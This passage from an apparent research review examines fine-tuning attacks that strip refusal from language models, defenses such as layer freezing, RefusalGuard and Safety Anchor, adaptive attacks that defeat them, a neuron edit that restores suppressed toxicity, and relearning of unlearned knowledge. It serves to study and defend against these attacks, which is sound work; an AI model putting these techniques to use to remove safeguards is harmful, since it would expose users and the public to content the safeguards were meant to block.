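The two measures disagree because many responses were neither refusals nor harmful. Across the six models, the share of responses without a refusal phrase that Llama-Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". The attack removed the usual wording of refusals more thoroughly than the tendency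 to object, which counting only refusal phrases would not have shown.

Freezing worked much better against smaller attacks. The next table shows refusal rates for those that Lee, Lee and colleagues compared. It omits OLMo-2-13B because 5 or 10 examples were not enough to remove its refusal even without freezing.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
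| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In the Llama model, refusal still held after fine-tuning on 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. Without freezing, five or fewer examples were enough to break refusal, so freezing at least doubled the number needed. The control did much worse in the first three models, so the benefit there came mainly from which layers were frozen. In Yi, freezing any set of layers of that size was enough.

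A provider is more likely to encounter a few harmful examples mixed into a customer's legitimate data. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task nearly as well as an unrestricted model. Without freezing, refusal fell to 10% or less. With 15 harmful examples, the frozen model refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests. Freezing can protect a customer whose data contains some harmful text by accident, but a deliberate attacker can overcome it by adding more harmful examples.

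### Where the damage moved

When the researchers patched the frozen Llama model, refusal no longer returned at layer 15. It stayed near zero up to layer 24 and came back only at layer 27 or 28. Some shift to later layers was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in the original and attacked models, so patching them changes nothing. The transition could have come right after layer 17, the last frozen layer, but it came ten layers later.

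Other freezing experiments suggest that the attack shifts to different layers only when the original location is frozen. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, which left the original location free to change, the transition stayed at layer 15 in all three runs. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, it moved to layer 29 or 30. As a check, the researchers patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from the frozen and attacked Llama model into the original. At layer 28 this removed refusal entirely, whereas activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 78% to 85%.

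A plausible explanation is that earlier layers detect that a request is harmful, and later layers turn this signal into a refusal. If training can't disturb the detection, it can still teach the later layers to respond differently to the same signal. Hase and colleagues give a similar explanation, that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

The other five models are weaker evidence of relocation. Their transitions moved to between two and nine layers above the last frozen layer, so freezing may have made much of the shift inevitable. In one OLMo-2-7B run, the transition was at layer 18 both with and without freezing. The researchers tried a full series of freezes only on Llama, and all their attacks used the same harmful dataset and training objective.

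Freezing can work in the OLMo models if it covers almost every layer. With all but the last layer frozen, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and Llama-Guard rated none of its responses unsafe. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%. The other four models refused at most 13%, although Qwen's responses were almost never unsafe. Freezing all but the first layer protected the OLMo models less, so the position of the frozen layers mattered here too. When only the first four layers could change, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the responses were unsafe. A customer who can train only one layer, however, may not be able to teach the model much.

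### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

A provider who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can also try to undo the damage. Lee, Lee and colleagues split the change in each weight matrix into components, ranked them by size and removed the largest two. In four models, this restored refusal to at least 76% in every run where the attack had worked. Removing two random components never raised it above 26%. The random components made up less of the total change, so this comparison doesn't show whether the choice of components mattered or only the amount removed.

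All of these attacks used the same short training procedure. The repair restored 74% of the original refusal rate instead of 99% when the researchers let LoRA change more of the matrices in the Llama model, and only 35% when they also trained for longer. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair. The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts the fine-tuning to it. After this attack, the repaired model refused nothing, and Llama-Guard rated 94% to 98% of its responses unsafe.

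The provider would also have had little warning. Lee, Lee and colleagues built a detector that checks the weight change for signs that the repair will fail, set to falsely flag about 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It caught only 3 of 14 failures, and 10 of the 11 it missed were ordinary, non-adaptive attacks.

Another repair, modeled on a published defense called Safe LoRA, keeps mainly the part of the fine-tuning change that lies along directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Against two ordinary attacks on Llama, it restored refusal to between 80% and 96%, compared with 28% to 78% when the researchers shrank the whole change by the same amount. Against two adaptive attacks aimed at the earlier repair, shrinking worked just as well, so using the safety-training directions gave no advantage. Both methods kept at most 17% of the change, so they would probably also remove much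 of what a customer had trained the model to do.

Adding the refusal direction back to an attacked model's activations was not a reliable repair either. In Llama, it raised refusal to 37% at best. In Qwen, one version of this repair raised refusal to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original had refused. Models differ in how much of the lost refusal lies along one direction. In OLMo-2-13B, copying back a single direction of the difference between the original and attacked activations was 89% to 100% as effective as copying back all the activations. In Llama, it was only 0% to 39% as effective.

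### Constraining refusal's representation

Two other defenses from 2026 have much better reported results. They limit how far fine-tuning can move the activations associated with refusal, instead of freezing layers.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, start by finding a small set of refusal directions in the activations of the original model. They keep all its weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations. The training objective is

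$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

Here h is an activation before the edit, h̃ is the same activation after it, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that part. The objective does not penalize edits in other directions, so the model can still learn a task.

RefusalGuard was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned on 10 harmful examples and then given three sets of harmful requests. After ordinary LoRA training, the attack succeeded on 69% to 75% of the requests. With RefusalGuard, it succeeded on 0.9% to 2%. The defense also helped when the training data was harmless. After training on math problems, attacks from one test set succeeded 36% of the time with ordinary LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the math problems was 81% with ordinary LoRA and 79.3%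 with RefusalGuard.

Part of the gap may come from the kind of fine-tuning, since LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations. A separate experiment varied only λ, the strength of the penalty. Attack success fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% at a moderate setting and 7% at the strongest, while the utility score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and 0.749. The penalty therefore has a substantial effect of its own, though smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

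In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) constrain only the final layer. They record the original model's final-layer activation on a few harmful prompts, called anchors, and during fine-tuning they penalize the squared distance between the current activation on each anchor and the recorded one. They argue that fine-tuning has too many ways around a constraint on earlier layers, whereas the model must compute every output token from the final-layer activation.

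Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned, with and without the defense, for 20 passes over datasets in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Averaged over four tasks, a moderation model rated 70.7% of the undefended model's responses to harmful requests as harmful, but only 5.7% of the defended model's. Average task performance was nearly the same, at 78.1 and 78.2. The defense also remained effective when training lasted 50 passes and when 30% of the data was harmful, and a single anchor worked about as well as eight.

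When Lu and colleagues moved the same constraint to other layers, the results resembled the relocation in the frozen Llama model. With the constraint at layer 2, 76.8% of responses were harmful. At layer 30 the figure was still 55.9%, so the two layers of free weights after it were enough to get around the constraint most of the time. The figure dropped to 5.8% only when the constraint was at the last layer, which they number 32.

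They also stress-tested defenses that limit how far a model can move from its original state. In one test, the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights stayed at about 0.9 between steps 60 and 600, while harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. Learning a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. In another test, they confined the weight changes to a randomly chosen subspace, and harmful behavior returned in all eight trials. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' theory that random steps do little damage, because training could still choose the most effective step within each subspace. The eight weight changes were nearly perpendicular to each other, so a defense that blocks one harmful direction leaves many others open.

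Neither defense has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Asif and Amiri used only 10 harmful examples. Simply freezing layers also protected the Llama model at that number, but failed at 25. Their penalty also covers only an edit's direct effect in its own layer, not what later layers do with the rest of the edit. Lu and colleagues have a stronger result because they used far more harmful data, but their attacker did not adjust the training to the anchors. The anchored activation directly determines only the first token of an answer, and the defense relies on the rest of the refusal to follow. The layer repair also seemed reliable across four models before someone trained against it.

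### Whether a location stays valid during training

All of these defenses use a map of the model made before the attack, or from an attack run without the defense. Asif and Amiri found that such a map can go out of date during ordinary fine-tuning, because the refusal directions they measured gradually rotated away from the original ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied this problem for other abilities in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on the task. The importance I of a connection is how much the output changes when they disrupt it. They measured the movement of a circuit during fine-tuning by adding up the changes in importance over all connections:

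$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \bigl| I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) \bigr|$$

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five tasks, including arithmetic and judging whether a review is positive, while training them to keep answering science questions. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task the model could already do well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. They relate this to earlier research that associates attention with skills, such as copying a pattern, and MLPs with facts.

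They then tested whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to which components to train. They trained all components, only the 800 in the circuit, or 800 random ones. On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training random components. The benefit seemed to come from training fewer weights rather than from which weights were trained.

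Studies of unlearning often find an advantage in targeting located components. To explain this, Chen and colleagues compared unlearning the WMDP biology questions, which mainly test facts, with unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. In the table, forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and the retained score is accuracy on the science questions.

| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | Retained score | Change in attention | Change in MLPs |
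|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

For biology, the circuit beat random components by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention, but for induction it led by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues argue that the biology circuit is still roughly valid after training because facts in MLPs move less, and they call the resulting success an "illusion of effectiveness". But if factual knowledge does stay in place, its location is a useful guide for unlearning it, even if the same method fails for skills. The evidence for a difference between facts and skills is weak. The gaps are small, the comparison covers one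 task of each kind, and forgetting of induction was already above 95% with random components, which left little room for improvement. The comparison also measured only forgetting and retention, not how quickly the biology knowledge would return.

Chen and colleagues suggest predicting where a circuit will be after training. As a first test, they fine-tuned a model without restrictions, found the circuit in the fine-tuned version, and used it to choose which components of the original model to train. This improved arithmetic accuracy, but it requires a full round of fine-tuning first to locate the circuit.

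Defenders face a further difficulty because freezing a region changes where fine-tuning changes the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues also mapped the damage after an unrestricted attack. Their map predicted where later attacks would cause damage while that region could still change, but once they froze it, the damage appeared elsewhere. A provider would therefore have to attack the defended model, locate the new damage, extend the defense and attack again. On Llama, the frozen region would have to grow from 18 layers to nearly the whole network, and even with 31 of 32 layers frozen, the model refused at most 3% of harmful requests.

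## Social bias and toxicity: often located, seldom tested for return

Researchers traced gender bias to small parts of language models several years before they did the same for refusal. But few have removed a located bias, trained the model further and measured how quickly the bias came back. Toxic language is better understood, though the best-known reversal came from editing the weights directly, not from fine-tuning.

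### Causal mediation in one sentence

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which also affects their health. The aspirin is then a mediator. The paper treats a language model's prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

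Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's share of the total effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes in the "man" prompt. If the ratio rises, some of the effect passes through that neuron.

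In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons. The important heads were mostly in the middle layers, while more than half of the important neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The two experiments used different sentences, which may explain some of the difference. The neurons' individual effects added up to 4.0, but changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one at a time would greatly underestimate their combined effect.

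The problem with calling these neurons the location of a bias is that the test also picks out neurons that carry gender in general, because replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the actual gender of the person in the sentence. *GKnow* (2026) presents evidence that stereotypical gender (nurses are women) and factual gender (actresses are women) share circuits, and predicts that they share individual neurons too. If so, deleting those neurons to remove the stereotype would also damage the model's knowledge of factual gender.

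### How few connections carry a bias

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied edges, the connections that carry information between components. They used gradients to estimate how much a bias measure would change if one edge carried activations from an altered prompt. For example, they replaced "Afghan people are so" with "Emirati people are so", because the models had shown no bias about Emiratis. The measure was the total probability of positive words among the ten most likely next words. For gender bias, the prompts used professions and the measure used male words instead.

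The reported figures only loosely support the conclusion that bias sits in a few edges. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, the measure fell by more than 90% within the top 40% of edges. In GPT-2 Large, the same drop took the top 60%. There was no comparison with random edges, and general damage to a model could also lower the probability of positive words.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They used 660 prompts to study a tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". According to the gradient estimates, this bias was very concentrated, with the top 1% of edges in Llama-2 accounting for more than 70% of it. But replacing the activations on those edges reduced the bias score by much less.

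| Model | Reduction in bias, top 1% of edges | Reduction in bias, random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The located edges mattered two to four times as much as random ones, but most of the bias remained. The steep curves in the gradient estimates seem to make the behavior look more localized than it is.

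The location also depends on the kind of bias and even on the wording. In Llama-2, Chandna and colleagues found the edges for nationality and gender bias mainly in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, whereas Prama and colleagues found theirs mainly in layers 16 to 23. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality sentence produced a set of top edges that overlapped minimally with the original set.

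Both groups then fine-tuned their models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the biases they were studying. Chandna and colleagues found noticeable changes in the important edges, although they state that this training didn't change the bias itself. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after. For positive continuations about "we", 92% of the edges stayed the same in GPT-2 Small but only 2% in Llama-2. Training meant to remove the bias left 98% of the edges in place in GPT-2 Small and none in Llama-3. With one fine-tuning run per condition, it is hard to tell how much of this change is real and how much is noise in the ranking. Either way, a developer could not rely on a map of the bias made before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with circuits for other tasks.

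### What else breaks

Chandna and colleagues also tested whether disrupting the located edges harms other abilities. They replaced activations on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2, then measured how well the models could recognize names and judge whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives the results for nationality bias.

| Model | Sentence | Bias | Grammar | Names |
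|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | with "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | with "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | "Afghan people are so" | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | with "As expected," | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

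Chandna and colleagues see a basic trade-off between debiasing and general ability, but the loss of ability varies widely. GPT-2 Small lost about a fifth of its performance when its bias was moderately reduced, while Llama-2 achieved a similar reduction with almost no loss for one of the two sentences. For gender bias, the reductions ranged from 1% to 29% and the performance losses from 0.2% to 10%.

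Prama and colleagues found severe damage to general language ability in all four of their models, whether they intervened on located edges or random ones. They acknowledge that some of the drop in bias may come from this damage.

A successful edit may also change a bias without removing it. In one example from *Fairness Pruning* (2026), zeroing neurons that responded to demographic attributes changed the model's text from physical violence against a group to institutional discrimination against it. The experiments used separate bias scores for questions whose context settles the answer and questions whose context doesn't. No edit lowered both scores, and in six of eight cases one rose as the other fell. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly reports that reducing one kind of bias often affected others, based on four debiasing methods and ten models. A fine-tuning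 test that tracked only the original bias would miss changes like these.

### Debiasing followed by fine-tuning

The clearest evidence on durability is older and comes from classifiers built on RoBERTa, a model with about 125 million weights. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) studied hate-speech detectors that flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They trained a detector with a penalty for relying on the names of groups, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without the penalty. The table shows how far each group's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate, summed over groups, so lower is better. The data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

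| First dataset → final dataset | Final dataset only | Both, no debiasing | Both, debiased on the first | Final dataset only, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → more Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The two middle columns isolate the effect of the earlier debiasing. Much of its benefit survived when both datasets came from the same source. With different sources, the remaining benefit was small compared with the variation between runs, and most of the apparent improvement came from the training on the second hate-speech dataset itself.

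Jin, Barbieri and colleagues also tried freezing everything except the new final layer. This should have preserved the debiasing, but it helped in only one of three cases, and bias increased in the other two. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the task and relies instead on simple cues such as group names. In the fine-tuned models, debiasing had reduced both the influence of group names on the prediction and the gradient of that influence, which made the influence less likely to change early in further training. Unlearning methods that search for flat regions use the same idea.

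Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, made a more localized edit. They found the directions in RoBERTa's word embeddings most associated with gender and subtracted them, then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from online biographies. The edit reduced bias before fine-tuning, as intended, but made almost no difference afterward. However strong the edit, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography that had originally used "he" as from one that had used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns.

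This doesn't show that suppressed bias returned quickly. Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a randomly initialized network with no pretraining, and it developed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). That network had no earlier bias to recover, so it must have learned the pattern from the biographies. These results can't be compared with those of Jin, Barbieri and colleagues to judge localized against distributed debiasing, because the two studies used different tasks and the fine-tuning data in Steed and colleagues' study taught the bias again.

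More recent research comes closer to testing whether bias returns. In *GRADIEND* (2025), researchers debiased several models and then fine-tuned them on a reasoning task about what pronouns refer to. GPT-2 lost the debiasing effect, while DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, kept it. The test provides little evidence about most of the other models because fine-tuning alone reduced their bias. According to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), parameter-efficient fine-tuning on harmless coding data made instruction-tuned models less fair, so training data can reduce fairness without containing stereotypes. Neither result shows whether the location of the original debiasing mattered.

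### Toxic vectors that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the model's final activations, then searched for MLP value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several promoted curses and insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers, subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

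They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, to make the non-toxic one more likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed, and the weights in every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less strongly.

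To reverse this, Lee, Bai and colleagues picked the seven neurons, out of about 98,000 in GPT-2 medium, whose value vectors best matched the probe and multiplied their incoming weights by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model's general prediction error stayed the same. The suppression was spread over much of the network, but that did not protect against someone who knew where to find a few of the neurons that produce toxic text.

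However, their explanation of how DPO works is incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set 256 toxic neurons in pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from changes elsewhere. Multiplying seven neurons' weights by ten probably overpowered those changes rather than undoing them. A useful control would be to amplify the same neurons in a model that had never learned toxic language, but no such model was available.

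### The missing experiment

None of this research tests whether localization predicts how easily fine-tuning can restore a behavior. Lee, Bai and colleagues reversed a widely spread suppression with a tiny edit, but the edit required no training, and they had no equally effective concentrated suppression for comparison. Localization may well predict ease of restoration for bias. *I CAN Debias* (2026) reports that neurons that counteract social bias are concentrated in the later layers, and these neurons would be an obvious target for such a test.

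The studies of edges and neurons can test the part of the clean-removal hypothesis that concerns damage, and most of their results count against it, but they do not show whether a removed bias returns. Prama and colleagues' use of random edges is a first step toward testing the null hypothesis, but it showed only that location affects the immediate reduction in bias. No published study appears to debias the same model in located and in random or unrestricted weights, then fine-tune each version to measure how fast the bias returns.

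Toxicity would be easier to test first. Lee, Bai and colleagues asked what would happen if training updated only the weights that elicit toxic text. Researchers could train one copy of GPT-2 medium that way, a second by updating only an equal number of random neurons, and a third without restrictions. They would stop when all three were equally toxic and equally fluent, then fine-tune them on the same data and count the steps until toxicity returned. Seven neurons may be too few for the first copy to reach the same toxicity and fluency as the others, so researchers would probably have to locate a larger set.

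Fine-tuning data is harder to choose for social bias, because ordinary text is full of the stereotypes that debiasing is meant to remove. A model fine-tuned on real biographies can learn them from scratch, as the network without pretraining did. The fine-tuning data would have to leave out the occupations used in the test, and a reference model that never learned the stereotypes would have to go through the same fine-tuning. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure how biased the new data is.

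## Measurements that compete with location as predictors

The null hypothesis gains support if another measurement predicts recovery and location adds nothing to the prediction. Candidates include how far unlearning moves the weights, which activation directions it changes, which weights training starts from, and what kind of text the model first learned from. Most have some supporting evidence, but it usually comes from a few models or one kind of attack, and researchers have rarely measured location in the same experiment.

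### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, then made it unlearn 500 airplane pictures that look unusual for their class. Typical pictures would not have suited this test, because a network usually recognizes them even if it never saw them in training.

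Many of the unlearned networks classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, roughly as many as a network retrained without those pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks for ten passes over the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained network still got about half of the forgotten pictures right, while several unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. The unlearned networks can't have learned the answers from the fine-tuning data, or the retrained network would have improved too.

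Some unlearning methods resisted better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. Their first measurement is the distance between the original weights and the unlearned ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second, linear mode connectivity, mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions and records the accuracy of each mixture:

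$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + a\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

If accuracy stays high as a goes from 0 to 1, the two networks are linearly connected. If it drops along the way, there is a barrier between them.

Networks whose weights moved farther during unlearning were generally harder to restore by fine-tuning. A barrier separated the original network from the retrained network and from some of the more resistant unlearned networks, but not from one of the most vulnerable. The paper's main text shows these relationships in plots, without a correlation coefficient.

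Siddiqui and colleagues also designed three unlearning methods to test the idea. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both made models much more resistant to relearning than existing methods did. The third rewards a barrier and produced a larger one than the other methods, but less distance and less resistance. They concluded that distance is the more reliable predictor.

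The noise method is especially relevant to localization because it protected the network without any information about where the forgotten pictures were stored. However, the most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so general damage may explain some of the resistance.

Distance is a weaker guide in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that resistance depended on which weights the update changed, not just on how far they moved. Which weights changed is a form of inferred location, so the paper is evidence that location can improve on distance as a predictor. The choice of attack can also change which unlearning method looks best. One method resisted best in every test when the attacker had both forgotten and retained examples, but the ranking was less stable when the attacker had only one kind. Some models withstood training on retained data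 but lost most of their protection when the attacker added forgotten examples. The attack recovered nothing from any model when it used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW optimizer.

Distance can also mean how far unlearning moves the activations. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares ordinary updates with updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten examples, models unlearned with the matrix-based updates recovered less of the forgotten text for every unlearning objective tested. With RMU, these updates had also moved the activations on that text farther from the original ones. The paper suggests that a longer move takes more fine-tuning to undo, but the two kinds of update differ in more than distance.

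A simpler predictor is the length of the fine-tuning that suppressed the behavior. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned to remove some of its rules. The longer this fine-tuning ran, the more steps it took to restore the rules. For the lowest-level rules, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression. A behavior that takes many steps to restore can therefore be strongly suppressed rather than missing from the network.

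### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at which directions change in a model's activations. They recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

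For each component, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

Here v is the direction of component k, and the activations h come from the original model (o), the unlearned model (u) and the relearned model (r). A ratio of 1 means complete reversal. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were more durable. The researchers saw the same pattern with several unlearning methods and with LoRA.

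Their theory says that the ratio depends on the component's variance σ² and the number of relearning steps T:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, the attack will have reversed 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. Reaching 95% along the second would take 3,000 steps.

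The formula depends on strong simplifications, including the assumption that the attacker's data varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. The proof is also incomplete because it shows that the attack pushes harder along high-variance directions, but not that these pushes lead back to the original activations.

If the formula holds, the number of changed directions matters less than their variance. A change confined to one low-variance direction would be slow to reverse even though it is highly concentrated, which the hypothesis that localized changes are easy to undo doesn't predict. A direction's variance still depends on where it lies in activation space, so this predictor competes with location measured by layers and weights, but not with location in every sense.

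Xiao and colleagues used the idea to design minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They added it to RMU and to MLP breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be perpendicular to the original ones. They also combined it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an existing technique that filters common directions out of each unlearning gradient. They attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them for 100 passes on 80% of the facts in the WMDP questions, then tested them on the other 20%. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, which was 57.6% for cybersecurity and 64.0% for biology in the original model.

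| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware training | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
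| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU alone lowered the score after relearning by at most 3.8 percentage points. CIR had a much larger effect, and adding MCU improved the result by another 3 to 6 points. CIR's success fits the same explanation because it also avoids common directions, although it filters weight updates rather than activations.

Results comparing MCU with sharpness-aware training, which looks for flat regions of the loss, are mixed, although Xiao and colleagues describe MCU as more reliable. Combined with CIR, MCU did better on biology and on a test of historical dates, but sharpness-aware training did better on cybersecurity. Without CIR, sharpness-aware training also did better on biology, scoring 48.5% after relearning against MCU's 57.5% (lower is better). Sharpness-aware training is still far from a complete defense. In *Unlearning That Lasts*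 (2025), retraining a model that had gone through NPO with sharpness-aware training raised its accuracy on forgotten questions from 15% to 58%.

Xiao and colleagues ran a better test of the explanation by removing the same number of other directions instead of the dominant ones. On cybersecurity, the model relearned to 31.6% after MCU removed the dominant directions, 36.9% after it removed middle ones and 37.6% after it removed random ones. On biology, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The choice of directions made a modest difference in this test. Few studies of location include both a random control of equal size and a relearning attack.

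The researchers also compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack. After relearning, the cybersecurity score was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it. But the MCU model had also gone through 208 unlearning steps, compared with 96 for the other, and longer suppression can slow relearning by itself. In another test, the attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. MCU resisted this attack well, but anyone who has the original model already has the knowledge the attack is meant to recover.

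### Starting again from fresh weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether a model's outputs can reveal how quickly it will relearn a removed ability. The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, with Korean as the ability to remove, and a second model, the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained two student models to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities, a method called distillation. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

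Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the fastest recovery for each. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when the ability being removed was multiplication and division.

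The two students gave nearly the same answers but had very different recovery budgets. Their starting weights predicted this difference, which testing their answers could not have done. An unlearning method could therefore make a model behave exactly as if it had never seen the forget set and still leave the removed behavior easy to restore.

An oracle is usually unavailable, so the researchers used unlearned models as teachers instead. Fresh students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. This works without locating anything because the student never receives the teacher's weights. The teacher may still store Korean, whether in one layer or throughout the network, but the student can't learn it from outputs that don't express it.

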